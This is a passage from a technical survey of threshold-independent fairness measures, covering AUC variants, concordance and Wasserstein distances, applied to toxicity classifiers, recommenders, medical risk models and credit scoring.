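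| Low separability within the group | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.48 | 0.48 |
| Wider spread, no overlap | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Wider spread, with overlap | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.03 | −0.03 |

A small shift hardly affects any AUC, because toxic comments still almost always score above harmless ones and a single threshold can still separate them. Only the AEGs are far from their ideal value. When the shift is large enough for harmless comments about the group to reach the scores of toxic background comments, BPSN falls to 0.76. A shift of similar size in the other direction lowers BNSP instead, so comparing the two shows which way the scores have moved. Subgroup AUC stays at 1 in all three cases, for the same reason that the within-group AUC gap is zero in the running example.

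Low separability means the model poorly distinguishes toxic from harmless comments within the group. The scores of the group's toxic comments have shifted down and those of its harmless comments up, so the two AEGs are large and have opposite signs. The AEGs are much more sensitive here than subgroup AUC, which falls only to 0.93.

If a group's scores are more spread out than the background's, but the scores of toxic and harmless comments still don't overlap, none of the five measures detects the difference. The group's toxic and harmless scores are each centred in the same place as the background's, so the group's comments score above and below background comments with the same label equally often. Separation still fails, and some thresholds would produce different error rates for the group and the background. Once the spread is wide enough for toxic and harmless comments to overlap, subgroup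 AUC falls to 0.92, while the AEGs stay close to zero.

Borkan and colleagues then applied the measures to two versions of Perspective, Jigsaw's public toxicity classifier. One test set had 77,000 short sentences, half of them toxic, built from templates with 50 identity terms. For sentences with the word "homosexual", the first version had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 and a BPSN AUC of 0.43. It almost always scored toxic sentences with the word higher than harmless ones with the word, but a harmless sentence with the word more often than not scored higher than a toxic sentence without it.

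Jigsaw had trained the later version to reduce this bias, and its BPSN for the same word was 0.91. But the AEG among harmless sentences fell only from 0.5 to 0.45. Harmless sentences with the word still scored higher than nearly all other harmless sentences, though fewer of them scored above toxic ones. Someone who looked only at the AUCs would have thought the bias was largely gone. Whether the remaining shift matters depends on how a site uses the scores. It could affect a site that hides comments at a strict threshold or sorts them by score, even if a well-chosen threshold would separate toxic from harmless comments.

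Real comments were harder. Borkan and colleagues collected 1.8 million and had people label 450,000 of them for the identities they mention. The new version did better on most measures for comments under 100 characters, which Jigsaw had focused on when adding training data. The two versions differed much less over comments of all lengths.

### Combining the measures into one number

Jigsaw first used a single number, pinned AUC, which is easier to report than five. Some of the same researchers had introduced it in 2018. To calculate it, an analyst pools a sample of comments about the group with an equally large sample of all comments and computes one AUC for the pool. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) explain in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* why they abandoned it. Like the overall AUC, pinned AUC is a weighted average of four AUCs, and the weights depend on how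 many toxic and harmless comments each sample contains.

They demonstrated the problem by deleting half of the harmless sentences with the word "gay" from the template test set. The classifier and its scores for the remaining sentences stayed the same, but the pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91. Most of the rise came from a change in the weights of the pinned AUC's components. This classifier's main fault was a low BPSN AUC, 0.57 for "gay". With equal numbers of toxic and harmless sentences, BPSN has a weight of 25 percent in the pinned AUC. After the deletion, two thirds of the sentences with "gay" were toxic, and the weight of BPSN fell to 17 percent.

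Real test sets are seldom balanced. In Borkan and colleagues' data, 8 percent of all comments labelled for toxicity were toxic, compared with 28 percent of those that mentioned homosexuality. The proportion also depends on how researchers gather the data. Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, report that harmful posts make up no more than 3 percent of tweets, so researchers often search for keywords or topics to find enough of them. A measure that changes with the share of toxic comments could therefore change with the search terms. The separate AUCs avoid this because each compares one set of toxic comments with one set of harmless ones.

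Pinned AUC is still in use. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) used it to audit five commercial moderation services in 2024, with toxic and harmless examples balanced within each group, which keeps the four weights equal. On ToxiGen, a collection of partly machine-written sentences about minority groups, OpenAI's service had a pinned AUC of 0.86 for sentences about Jewish people and Google's had 0.49. The low figure does not show what kind of mistake Google's service was making. To find out, Hartmann and colleagues had to look at its decisions at a threshold, where it flagged 385 of the 400 sentences about Jewish people as toxic, although only 200 were. BPSN and BNSP could have shown without a threshold whether harmless sentences were scoring too high.

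Other evaluations combine the newer measures. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, tested three small open language models as toxicity classifiers on Jigsaw's comments to see whether quantization increases bias. Quantization stores a model's parameters with fewer bits so that the model needs fewer computing resources to run. They averaged subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC separately across the identity groups, using a generalized mean, which can give extra weight to the groups with the lowest AUCs. They then averaged the three results into one "Bias AUC", where higher is better.

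At full precision, the Bias AUC was 0.487 for Gemma, 0.739 for Llama and 0.742 for Qwen. Across five quantization methods, it changed by at most 0.008 for Llama and Qwen but ranged from 0.412 to 0.551 for Gemma. Al Hakim and colleagues also report a final score that is one quarter overall AUC and three quarters Bias AUC, which implies that the overall AUC was about 0.50 for Gemma, no better than chance, and about 0.75 for the other two. In all three models the Bias AUC is within about 0.015 of the overall AUC, so it mostly reflects how well the model detects toxicity in general. Gemma's low Bias AUC is therefore not good evidence that it is by far the most biased of the three.

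*Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026), which evaluates a hate speech classifier, reports the three generalized means separately. This distinguishes false alarms from missed abuse, but averaging over groups hides which group is affected.

### Recommendations

Recommender systems rank items for a user, and they can treat groups of items unfairly, for example by placing posts by one group of people lower than they should. In *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019) treat a clicked item as a positive and an unclicked one as a negative. They define pairwise accuracy as the chance that the system ranks the clicked item above a relevant unclicked item for the same user and occasion. They split it into intra-group accuracy, for pairs of items from the same group, and inter-group accuracy, for pairs from different groups.

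They illustrate the need for the split with six items, three from group A and three from group B. Suppose one user clicks A1 when the order is A2, A3, B1, A1, B2, B3, and another clicks B1 when the order is A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3. Both clicked items rank fourth, above two of the other five, so the pairwise accuracy is 2/5 in each case. But A1 ranks above two of the three items from B, while B1 ranks below all three items from A and above both of the other items from B.

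Clicks are a poor guide to preferences when users mostly see what the system already ranks highly. Beutel and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on a small share of traffic in a large Google recommender system. They picked two relevant items at random, showed them in random order in the second and third positions, and recorded which one the user clicked. They also compared clicks that led to similar levels of engagement, so that the measure would not favor clickbait.

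The group of concern made up about 0.2 percent of items. Pairwise accuracy for the remaining items was 8.3 percent higher than for this group overall, 14.9 percent higher in intra-group comparisons and 35.6 percent higher in inter-group comparisons. These percentages are relative differences in accuracy, since the company would not publish the accuracies themselves. The intra-group difference disappeared when the researchers excluded pairs of very similar items, which are hard to rank. The inter-group difference was more serious because the system tended to rank the group's items below others even when the user preferred them.

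Calibration does not prevent inter-group accuracy from differing between groups. Beutel and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts each item's click rate as its group's average. The model is calibrated within each group, but it ranks every item from the more popular group above every item from the other, so inter-group accuracy is 1 for the more popular group and 0 for the other.

### Events that happen over time

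Many medical models predict when something will happen as well as whether it will. Analysts usually evaluate them with the concordance index, the chance that, of two patients, the one who has the event earlier also has the higher risk score. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, extend the xAUC to this setting with a group-conditional concordance index, or xCI:

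xCI(A, B) = Pr(the member of A has the higher risk score, given that the member of A has the event first)

If both patients come from the same group, this is the ordinary concordance index for that group. A high risk score counts as favourable here because it moves a patient up the queue for preventive care.

Some patients leave a study before having the event, so for many pairs it is unknown who had it first. Wang and colleagues use only pairs in which the earlier event was recorded. Because these pairs are not a random sample, each is weighted by the inverse of the estimated probability that both patients would still be under observation at the time of that event. The overall concordance index for the observed pairs is again a weighted average of the within-group and cross-group values. If members of A usually have the event later than members of B, the A member has it first in few cross-group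 pairs, and poor ranking in those pairs barely affects the overall index.

Wang and colleagues tested several models that predict deaths among 7,874 residents of a Minnesota county aged 50 or over. A standard survival model that included sex had a concordance index of 0.598 for men and 0.668 for women. In comparisons between a man and a woman, the model had given the higher risk to the person who died first with probability 0.805 when that person was the man, but only 0.426, worse than chance, when it was the woman. Raising every man's score by the same amount improves the ranking when the man died first and worsens it when the woman did, but does not change the concordance index within either sex.

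Removing sex from the model brought the two cross-group values to 0.641 and 0.628. The researchers then altered the data so that two blood measurements differed systematically between men and women. The model without sex could now pick up the difference through these measurements, and the values moved apart again to 0.775 and 0.465.

When the same type of model was used to predict stroke within ten years in three American cohort studies, its concordance index was 0.718 for Black participants and 0.754 for white participants. For cross-group pairs, with one Black and one white participant, it was 0.835 when the Black participant had the stroke first and 0.622 when the white participant did. The within-group comparison slightly favours white participants, but the cross-group comparison strongly favours Black participants, since a higher score brings care sooner.

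Wang and colleagues also evaluated PREVENT, the American Heart Association's equations for cardiovascular risk, on about 20,000 patients. The table rearranges their results by the sex of each patient in the pair:

| Outcome | Man before man | Woman before man | Man before woman | Woman before woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cardiovascular disease | 0.745 | 0.755 | 0.815 | 0.825 |
| Atherosclerotic disease | 0.698 | 0.700 | 0.792 | 0.801 |
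| Heart failure | 0.823 | 0.823 | 0.862 | 0.861 |

The cross-group values for all cardiovascular disease are 0.815 when the man has the event first and 0.755 when the woman does. Wang and colleagues infer that PREVENT would more often place women wrongly behind men, though they consider the disparity modest. The full set of four values suggests that accuracy depends almost entirely on the sex of the patient who has the event later. Women with early events are ranked about as accurately as men with early events when both are compared with the same later patients. Men with later events, however, are harder than women with later events to rank below early cases of either sex. An auditor who wanted to reduce the asymmetry would start by examining why those men's scores are so high.

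## What equal AUCs guarantee once a threshold is chosen

An AUC averages over many thresholds, but a lender approves or refuses loans using one. Two groups can have equal AUCs and very different error rates at that threshold. Vogel and colleagues examine how much AUC-based conditions guarantee, starting from the form these conditions share, which sets one AUC equal to another.

### Five elementary differences

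Not every equation between two AUCs is a sensible fairness condition. If A's positives have the same distribution as B's, and A's negatives the same distribution as B's, then every score satisfies separation, so a sensible condition should also hold for every score. Vogel and colleagues prove that any condition meeting this requirement amounts to setting a weighted sum of five differences to zero.

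In the table, Pr(A⁺ > B⁻) is the chance that a random positive from group A outscores a random negative from group B, with ties counting half. With these signs, a positive value always means A's members rank higher.

| Difference | In symbols | In words | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| D₁ | Pr(A⁻ > B⁻) − ½ | The groups' negatives against each other | 0.375 |
| D₂ | Pr(A⁺ > B⁺) − ½ | The groups' positives against each other | 0.4375 |
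| D₃ | Pr(A⁺ > A⁻) − Pr(B⁺ > A⁻) | Each group's positives against A's negatives | 0.375 |
| D₄ | Pr(A⁺ > B⁻) − Pr(B⁺ > A⁻) | Each group's positives against the other group's negatives | 0.4375 |
| D₅ | Pr(A⁺ > B⁻) − Pr(B⁺ > B⁻) | Each group's positives against B's negatives | 0.0625 |

The number five comes from counting pairs. Four sets form six pairs, and any AUC between mixtures of the sets is a weighted average of those pairs' AUCs and, where a set is compared with itself, one half. When the groups are identical, the two same-label AUCs equal one half, and the other four equal each other. Any departure from this pattern can therefore be described by five numbers, which are the differences of the two same-label AUCs from one half and three differences among the other four AUCs.

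The measures from the previous sections all fit this form. As before, p_A and p_B are the groups' shares of all positives, and n_A and n_B are their shares of all negatives.

| Measure | In terms of the five | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| AEG among negatives | D₁ | 0.375 |
| AEG among positives | D₂ | 0.4375 |
| xAUC disparity | D₄ | 0.4375 |
| Within-group AUC gap | D₃ − D₄ + D₅ | 0 |
| BNSP of A minus BNSP of B | n_A D₃ + n_B D₅ | 0.219 |
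| BPSN of B minus BPSN of A | D₄ − p_A D₃ − p_B D₅ | 0.219 |

In the last two rows, "positive" means the favourable label, so BNSP compares a group's positives with the background's negatives, and BPSN compares the background's positives with a group's negatives. In Jigsaw's toxicity data, toxic comments are the positives, so the two names swap. The rows follow Vogel and colleagues in using the whole population as the background, so they are the gaps in the balanced measures xAUC¹ and xAUC⁰. Borkan and colleagues exclude the group from the background, so with two groups the difference between BNSP and BPSN is D₄.

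The within-group gap is zero in the running example because three nonzero terms cancel: 0.375 − 0.4375 + 0.0625 = 0. Any measure that adds several of the five differences can hide a disparity in this way, so an auditor learns more by looking at the five separately.

Some published measures fall outside the family. *Stochastic Methods for AUC Optimization subject to AUC-based Fairness Constraints* (2022) uses a broader definition, the absolute difference between any two AUCs over chosen subsets. In its first example, which compares all of one group with all of the other, fairness requires an AUC of one half. This condition is related to independence and can fail even when separation holds. Suppose that 75 percent of A and 25 percent of B repay, that everyone who repays scores higher than everyone who defaults, and that people with the same label have the same score distribution in both groups.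 A random member of A then outscores a random member of B with probability 0.75.

### Where the curves cross

Suppose group A's positives score 45 and 55 and group B's score 20 and 80. Both of A's scores fall between B's, so a randomly chosen positive from A outscores one from B half the time, and the AEG is zero. At a threshold of 60, none of A's positives pass and half of B's do. At 40, all of A's pass and half of B's do. At 50, half of each group's positives pass, so the true positive rates are equal.

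Adding defaulters does not reveal the problem. If every defaulter in both groups scores 10, the score separates good borrowers from defaulters perfectly, and all five differences are zero. Every measure in the second table is therefore zero. But a lender with a threshold of 60 still refuses all of A's good borrowers.

The threshold of 50 illustrates a general result. The AEG is an average of gaps in true positive rates. If the gap varies continuously and averages zero, it cannot be always positive or always negative, so it must be zero somewhere. Borkan and colleagues prove this for the AEG. Vogel and colleagues make the same argument for AUC conditions in general, where two continuous ROC curves with the same area under them must cross. Equal areas do not determine where the curves cross or how far apart they are elsewhere.

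Vogel and colleagues give an example from lending in which two groups satisfy an AUC condition. At a threshold of 0.85, the bank still wrongly refuses 30 percent of the creditworthy applicants in one group and 60 percent in the other. The two rates are equal only at a threshold of 0.72. A risk-averse bank has no reason to choose 0.72, and it could not identify that threshold as the fair one from the AUCs.

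Whether equal AUCs guarantee even one fair threshold depends on which AUCs are equal. The guarantee holds when the two AUCs share a set, as in D₃, where both groups' positives are compared with A's negatives. Both ROC curves then have the same horizontal axis, and each point on it corresponds to the same threshold for both curves. The guarantee also holds for D₁, D₂, D₅ and the BPSN and BNSP comparisons in the table. In all these cases, only one of the two error rates has to match where the curves cross.

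The within-group gap and the xAUC disparity compare AUCs that have no set in common. When the AUCs are equal, their ROC curves still cross, but the groups can reach the crossing at different thresholds, and there may be no threshold at which the groups match on either error rate. Suppose the scores in each set are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. A's good borrowers average 70 and its defaulters 55, while B's average 75 and 50. Both cross-group AUCs are 0.921, so the xAUC disparity is zero, but B has the higher true positive rate and the lower false positive rate at every threshold. At a threshold of 62.5, 89 percent of B's good borrowers and 77 percent of A's pass, as do 11 percent of B's defaulters and 23 percent of A's. Similarly, adding a constant to all of one group's scores leaves the within-group gap unchanged but can make both error rates differ between the groups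 at every threshold.

*Fairness for AUC via Feature Augmentation* (2021) proposes collecting more information to rank members of the group with the lower AUC more accurately. It acknowledges that the method considers only the total area under each ROC curve, even though each curve is better in a different region when the two cross.

### Pointwise ROC constraints

Vogel and colleagues' remedy is to control the gap at particular points. They plot an ROC curve for two sets with the same label, such as A's negatives against B's. For each value α between 0 and 1, let t(α) be the threshold at which B's false positive rate is α. The curve's height at α is A's false positive rate at that same threshold, and its distance from the diagonal is the gap between the groups:

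Δ(α) = FPR of A at t(α) − α

A score with equal false positive rates at every threshold has Δ(α) = 0 for every α. Building the curve from the two groups' positives instead gives the gap in true positive rates. This curve compares the groups at the same threshold, while the curves behind ABROCA compare them at equal false positive rates.

Requiring Δ to be zero everywhere, for both labels, is equivalent to requiring separation. A pointwise constraint is weaker. The lender picks a few values α₁, …, α_m in the range where its threshold could plausibly fall and requires |Δ(α_k)| ≤ ε at each, where ε is a small tolerance. Vogel and colleagues also train models under such constraints.

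For example, a lender that will never accept more than 20 percent of B's defaulters could choose the points 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. These points control only the false positive rate, so the true positive rate needs its own points covering the same thresholds. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) finds that, as the threshold rises, the false positive gap between demographic groups approaches zero while the false negative gap approaches one. Someone who checked only false positives at high thresholds would miss the large gap in false negatives.

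A few points are enough because error rates cannot jump about freely between them. Vogel and colleagues assume that the distribution functions of all four sets are smooth, and that their slopes lie between two positive constants, b and B, over the whole range of scores. In other words, no part of the scale is nearly empty of any set and none is extremely crowded. They then bound the gap at every intermediate point by

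ε + C × (largest spacing between neighbouring points),

where C depends only on the ratio B/b. To see why, note that the slope of the curve at α is the density of A's negatives at t(α) divided by that of B's, so it lies between b/B and B/b. The diagonal has a slope of 1, so the gap Δ can grow by at most B/b − 1 per unit of α. No point lies further than half a spacing from its nearest neighbour among the chosen points, and it follows that C = ½(B/b − 1) is large enough.

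If the density of one group's negatives is never more than twice the other's, C is one half. With points 0.05 apart and a tolerance of 0.01, the groups' false positive rates then differ by at most 0.035 at any threshold between the first and last points.

The assumption is hard to meet with real scores, which usually thin out towards the ends of the scale. There b is close to zero, and the bound is too large to be useful at the strict thresholds a cautious lender would use. A simpler argument needs no assumption about slopes, because neither group's false positive rate can fall as the threshold is lowered. Between two neighbouring points, group B's rate lies between α_k and α_{k+1}, and group A's lies between α_k − ε and α_{k+1} + ε, so the gap is at most the spacing plus ε, or 0.06 in the example. This bound is tighter than the first whenever the constant B is more than three times b.

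Vummintala, Das and Gujar (2024), in *FROC*, ask for a similar guarantee at every threshold. Their condition, "equalized ROC", limits the sum of the two gaps:

|FPR of A − FPR of B| + |TPR of A − TPR of B| ≤ ε at every threshold

In the running example, the two groups' ROC curves coincide, but the sum still reaches 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 at a threshold of 57. To check the condition in practice, Vummintala and colleagues sample both groups at the same evenly spaced thresholds and join the points with straight lines. They need only an upper limit on how fast the rates change to bound the error this causes in the AUC.

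Their method for adjusting scores assumes that one group's ROC curve lies mostly above the other's, and they leave crossing curves to future work. They justify this assumption by observing that the curves in their data either don't cross or cross where the false positive rate is at most 0.2 or the true positive rate is at least 0.5, regions where they think practitioners seldom operate. That is doubtful in lending, because a bank that wants few defaults operates at a low false positive rate, and a bank would lose a lot of business if it turned away more than half of its good applicants.

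### Averaging over part of the range

Partial AUC is a compromise between an average over everything and control at single points. The usual version measures the area under the ROC curve only up to some false positive rate. As *FairPOT* points out, such a limit is hard to connect to practical needs. If 3 percent of patients have a disease, doctors may know that they want to concentrate on the 10 percent with the highest scores, but not what false positive rate this implies. *FairPOT* therefore defines partial AUC over the top share of the population. Let t be the score that a share α of everyone reaches or exceeds. The partial cross-group AUC is

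Pr(a positive of A outscores a negative of B, given that both score at least t)

and the fairness measure is the absolute difference between this probability and the one with A and B exchanged. Since t comes from the pooled scores, the region starts at the same score in both groups. A limit on each group's own false positive rate would usually put the groups at different scores.

However, requiring both people to score at least t excludes positives who score below it. Suppose 90 of A's 100 good borrowers score at least t but only five of B's 100 do, and those five outscore every defaulter from A who also scores at least t. The partial cross-group AUC for B's positives is then a perfect 1, even though the calculation leaves out B's other 95 good borrowers. An auditor who uses this measure should also report each group's true positive rate at t, which is the share of its positives who score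 at least t.

If the average gap in true positive rates over a range is zero and the gap is continuous, the rates are equal somewhere in that range, so a narrower range locates that point more precisely. The rates can still differ on either side of it, and narrowing the range limits the difference only if the rates change slowly.

Other proposals still average over all thresholds but compute the average differently. *Exploring AUC-like metrics to propose threshold-independent fairness evaluation* develops a series of AUC-like measures for uses such as credit scoring, where operators adjust the threshold as the economy changes. Anyone defining such an average has to choose how much weight each threshold gets and whether gaps in opposite directions cancel.

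Baranovski (2026) shows in *One Curve, Different Weights* that AUC equals one half plus the average Youden index (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate), with each threshold weighted by how many scores lie there. Each group's AUC takes its weights from that group's own scores, so the two AUCs average over different thresholds. In the running example, a threshold of 75 falls among A's scores but above all of B's, while a threshold of 20 falls among B's scores but below all of A's. This is another explanation of why shifting a group's scores doesn't change the within-group gap.

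Baranovski's solution is to use the same weighting of thresholds for both groups. Suppose a lender is equally likely to choose any threshold between 50 and 70. In the running example, the true positive rate then averages 0.875 in A and 0.25 in B, and the false positive rate averages 0.2 in A and 0 in B. The average Youden index is therefore 0.675 for A and 0.25 for B, even though the two groups have equal AUCs.

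The Youden index can also be equal in two groups whose acceptance rates differ, because it subtracts the acceptance rate for defaulters from the rate for good borrowers. At a threshold of 47, the index is 0.5 in both groups, but the lender accepts all of A's good borrowers and half of A's defaulters, compared with half of B's good borrowers and none of B's defaulters. Averaging each rate separately over thresholds, with the same fixed weights, avoids this cancellation, but gaps at different thresholds can still cancel unless their absolute values are used.

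Checking a few chosen points has also been applied to independence, which does not involve labels. Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, fix several thresholds z₁, …, z_M and require a given share ℓ_m of each group to score at most z_m. They argue that requiring equality over the whole distribution reduces accuracy too much, and that rules and audits often use a few points anyway. British pay-gap reporting, for instance, uses medians and quartiles, and lending audits use approval rates at the actual cut-offs.

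If the chosen points are the three quartiles, the groups' approval rates are equal at those three thresholds and can differ by up to 25 percentage points at thresholds in between, by the same argument as for pointwise ROC constraints. Adding points reduces this maximum difference and brings the condition closer to full independence. A distance such as Wasserstein-1 tests full independence directly, since it is zero only when the two groups' score distributions are identical.

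## The Wasserstein distance between groups' scores

The Wasserstein-1 distance between two sets of scores is the smallest average change in score needed to turn one set into the other. In the running example, A's positives score 60, 70, 80 and 90 and B's score 35, 45, 55 and 65. Raising each of B's scores by 25 points produces A's, and no other way of matching the two sets needs a smaller average change, so the distance is 25 points. The measure comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material from one arrangement to another with the least work, which is why some researchers call it the earth mover's distance.

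### Three equivalent definitions

The first definition matches people. Pair each member of one group with a member of the other, and average the absolute differences between their scores. The distance is the smallest average that any matching can achieve:

W₁(A, B) = minimum over all matchings of the average of |a − b|

Matching people in order of score, lowest with lowest and highest with highest, always gives the smallest average difference. The reverse order would pair 60 with 65, 70 with 55, 80 with 45 and 90 with 35, for an average of 27.5 points instead of 25. If the groups differ in size, a matching can split one person's weight among several people in the other group.

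Matching in order compares people at the same rank within their own groups. The quantile function Q(u) gives a group's score at rank u, so that Q(0.5) is its median. The second definition is the area between the two groups' quantile functions:

W₁(A, B) = ∫₀¹ |Q_A(u) − Q_B(u)| du

A quantile function is a CDF with the axes swapped, and swapping the axes does not change the area between two curves. The third definition is therefore the area between the CDFs:

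W₁(A, B) = ∫ |F(t; A) − F(t; B)| dt

*Why the 1-Wasserstein distance is the area between the two marginal CDFs* (2021) covers this last equality, and *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) gives a short proof of all three. The proof starts from the fact that the difference between two scores is the length of the range of thresholds that separate them. For example, every threshold between 35 and 60 accepts a person who scores 60 and rejects one who scores 35, and that range is 25 points long. The average difference in a matching therefore depends on how many pairs each threshold separates.

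At a threshold of 62, three of B's positives score too low, but only one of A's does. That one can be paired with only one of B's three, so the threshold separates at least two of the four pairs in any matching. It separates exactly two when the scores are matched in order and all four when they are matched in reverse. In general, a threshold t separates at least a share |F(t; A) − F(t; B)| of the pairs in any matching, and matching in order achieves this minimum at every threshold.

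Adding up the area between the CDFs of the two groups' positives confirms the figure of 25 points:

| Part of the scale | Gap between the CDFs | Width | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 to 45 | 0.25 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 45 to 55 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| 55 to 60 | 0.75 | 5 | 3.75 |
| 60 to 65 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 65 to 70 | 0.75 | 5 | 3.75 |
| 70 to 80 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| 80 to 90 | 0.25 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Total | | | 25 |

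### An average over all thresholds

Since the gap between two CDFs at a threshold is the gap in acceptance rates there, dividing the area by the length of the scale gives the average gap:

W₁(A, B) ÷ length of the scale = average over all thresholds of |acceptance rate of A − acceptance rate of B|

For the positives in the running example, this is 25 ÷ 100, or 0.25. Since everyone in the comparison is a positive, the acceptance rates are true positive rates. If a lender picked a threshold between 0 and 100 at random, the expected gap in true positive rates would be 0.25.

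Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, proved this identity for scores between 0 and 1. They used it to measure how far a score departs from strong demographic parity, since the average gap is zero only when the groups' scores have the same distribution. They also showed that if an analyst changed B's scores to match the distribution of A's, moving them as little as possible on average, the distance divided by the length of the scale would be the chance that a random member of B gets a different decision at a random threshold.

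One of their experiments shows that measuring disparity at a single threshold can mislead. It used data from a bank's marketing campaign, with five age bands as the groups. A standard repair adds a constant to each group's scores so that acceptance rates match at a threshold of 0.5. This cut the disparity there from 0.135 to 0.018, but the average gap over 100 evenly spaced thresholds, summed over pairs of age bands, rose from 0.61 to 1.057.

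*Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proposed the same quantity under the name ABCC, for the area between the cumulative density function curves. It was meant to replace two common measures of demographic parity, the gap in acceptance rates at one threshold and the difference in average scores, because either can be zero even when the groups' score distributions differ.

The average gives every threshold the same weight, including those no lender would use. In the running example, thresholds below 35 and above 90 make up 45 percent of the scale and add nothing to the area. The average gap in true positive rates is 0.45 over the rest of the scale and 0.625 between thresholds of 50 and 70. Anyone who knows the plausible range of thresholds should therefore also report the average over that range.

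### Comparing everyone, or people with the same label

An auditor can check independence by calculating the distance between all of A's scores and all of B's. Separation requires two distances, one between the scores of the groups' positives and one between the scores of their negatives. In the running example, all three distances are 25 points.

The three distances usually differ. Suppose that in both groups everyone who repays scores 80 and everyone who defaults scores 20, and that 75 percent of A and 25 percent of B repay. Both separation distances are zero, but the independence distance is 30 points, because half of B would have to move 60 points to match A. The reverse can also happen. Suppose instead that half of each group repays, and that half of each group scores 80 and the other half 20. If the scores identify the repayers perfectly in A but are unrelated to repayment in B, the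 independence distance is zero and the distance between the two groups' repayers is 30 points.

Becker and colleagues calculated the separation distances for a logistic regression on the Adult income data. As a share of the score range, the distance between men and women was 0.161 among people who earned more than $50,000 and 0.118 among those who earned less. Women were at a disadvantage at essentially every threshold, so a high-earning woman was on average 16 percentage points less likely to pass than a high-earning man. With XGBoost, a more flexible model, the distance was 0.087 among high earners and 0.101 among lower earners.

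The choice of comparison should depend on the harm at issue. Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026) can penalise any of these distances when training credit models with their method, *findr*, but they focus on people with the same outcome because wrong decisions matter so much in lending. *RECAST* (2026), which is about reconstructing models from limited data, reports both the independence and the separation versions as "threshold-invariant" disparities, which it describes as persisting across all thresholds. That description is too strong, because a distance above zero shows only a gap at some thresholds. In the running example, the true positive rates are equal at thresholds of 28 and 95.

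### The difference in means, and which group the gap favours

The distance is never smaller than the difference between the groups' average scores:

W₁(A, B) ≥ |mean of A − mean of B|

In any matching, the signed differences a − b average to the mean of A minus the mean of B. The Wasserstein distance averages their absolute values, so positive and negative differences cannot cancel, and the distance is at least as large as the gap between the means. The two are equal when the CDFs never cross, as in the running example, where the positives' means are 75 and 50 and the distance is 25.

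When the CDFs cross, the distance is larger than the difference in means. In the previous section's example, where every AUC-based measure was zero, A's good borrowers score 45 and 55 and B's score 20 and 80. Both sets of scores average 50, but the Wasserstein distance between them is 25 points because each of B's scores is 25 points from its counterpart in A.

That is the same distance as in the running example, though the two situations are very different. In the running example, A has the higher true positive rate wherever there is a gap. In the crossing example, A has the higher rate at thresholds between 20 and 45, and B has it between 55 and 80. To distinguish these cases, an analyst can split the area into two parts:

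part that favours A = ∫ max(F(t; B) − F(t; A), 0) dt

part that favours B = ∫ max(F(t; A) − F(t; B), 0) dt

The two parts add up to the Wasserstein distance, and the first minus the second is the difference in means. They are 25 and 0 points in the running example. In the crossing example they are 12.5 points each, but a cautious lender with a high threshold would see only the part that favours B.

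*Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020), by Alexey Miroshnikov and colleagues at the American lender Discover Financial Services, introduced this split for auditing models before anyone has set a threshold. It also extends the split to people with the same label. In one of its examples, a risk model's main input varies more in one group than in the other, so the first group's scores are more spread out and each group has an advantage over part of the scale.

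Comparing only means can make a disparity seem nearly eliminated. Han and colleagues trained a neural network on American census data about employment and penalised it for differences between men's and women's average scores. The difference in averages fell by 94 percent, from 6.73 to 0.39 percentage points, but the average gap in acceptance rates fell by only 54 percent, from 7.12 to 3.30 points. These figures imply that gaps favouring one sex contributed about 1.8 points to the remaining 3.30 and gaps favouring the other about 1.5, so most of the remaining disparity cancelled out in the means.

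The split can also reveal that a disparity has changed direction. Becker and colleagues fitted a model to the German credit data and calculated both parts for the rank-based version of the distance. Among good borrowers, the distance between men and women was 0.083, and 99 percent of it was to women's disadvantage. After they removed sex from the inputs, the distance was 0.048, and 93 percent of it was in women's favour. A reader who saw only the totals might conclude that the change had removed a little under half of the bias against women. However, the second gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32), so the results are better evidence that the disadvantage to women disappeared than that the model came to favour them.

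### Testing against a tolerance

Two groups' scores are almost never distributed identically, so an auditor may want to know whether the distance is small enough. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Fairness with Utility Trade-offs*, built a statistical test for this purpose. Its null hypothesis has two parts:

- the average gap in acceptance rates over all thresholds is at most ε
- the average benefit of the decisions is at least r

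In lending, r could be a minimum expected repayment and ε the largest average gap in approval rates that the auditor will tolerate.

The test projects the observed distribution of applicants' features onto the closest distribution that would satisfy both conditions, and measures the squared Wasserstein distance between the two. The auditor rejects the hypothesis if this distance is larger than chance can plausibly explain. The cut-off comes from an upper bound, which makes the test conservative, so a failure to reject is weak evidence that a score is fair.

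Chen and colleagues applied the test to classifiers trained on COMPAS and two other data sets. The test was less likely to reject classifiers that were more strongly regularised, but they found a clear trade-off with accuracy. Regularisation pulls a model's coefficients towards zero, and a model with coefficients near zero gives everyone almost the same score. The distance between groups is then small only because the score hardly distinguishes between people.

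The test is also limited for audits because its formal condition compares the scores that the two group labels would produce over one shared distribution of the other features. A score that ignored group membership would always have a distance of zero under this condition, even if one group had lower incomes and therefore lower scores. The ordinary Wasserstein distance would detect that gap because it is calculated from the scores that members of each group actually receive.

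### Squared distances in regression and insurance

Work on regression and insurance pricing often uses the Wasserstein-2 distance, which squares the gap at each rank before averaging:

W₂(A, B) = √( ∫₀¹ (Q_A(u) − Q_B(u))² du )

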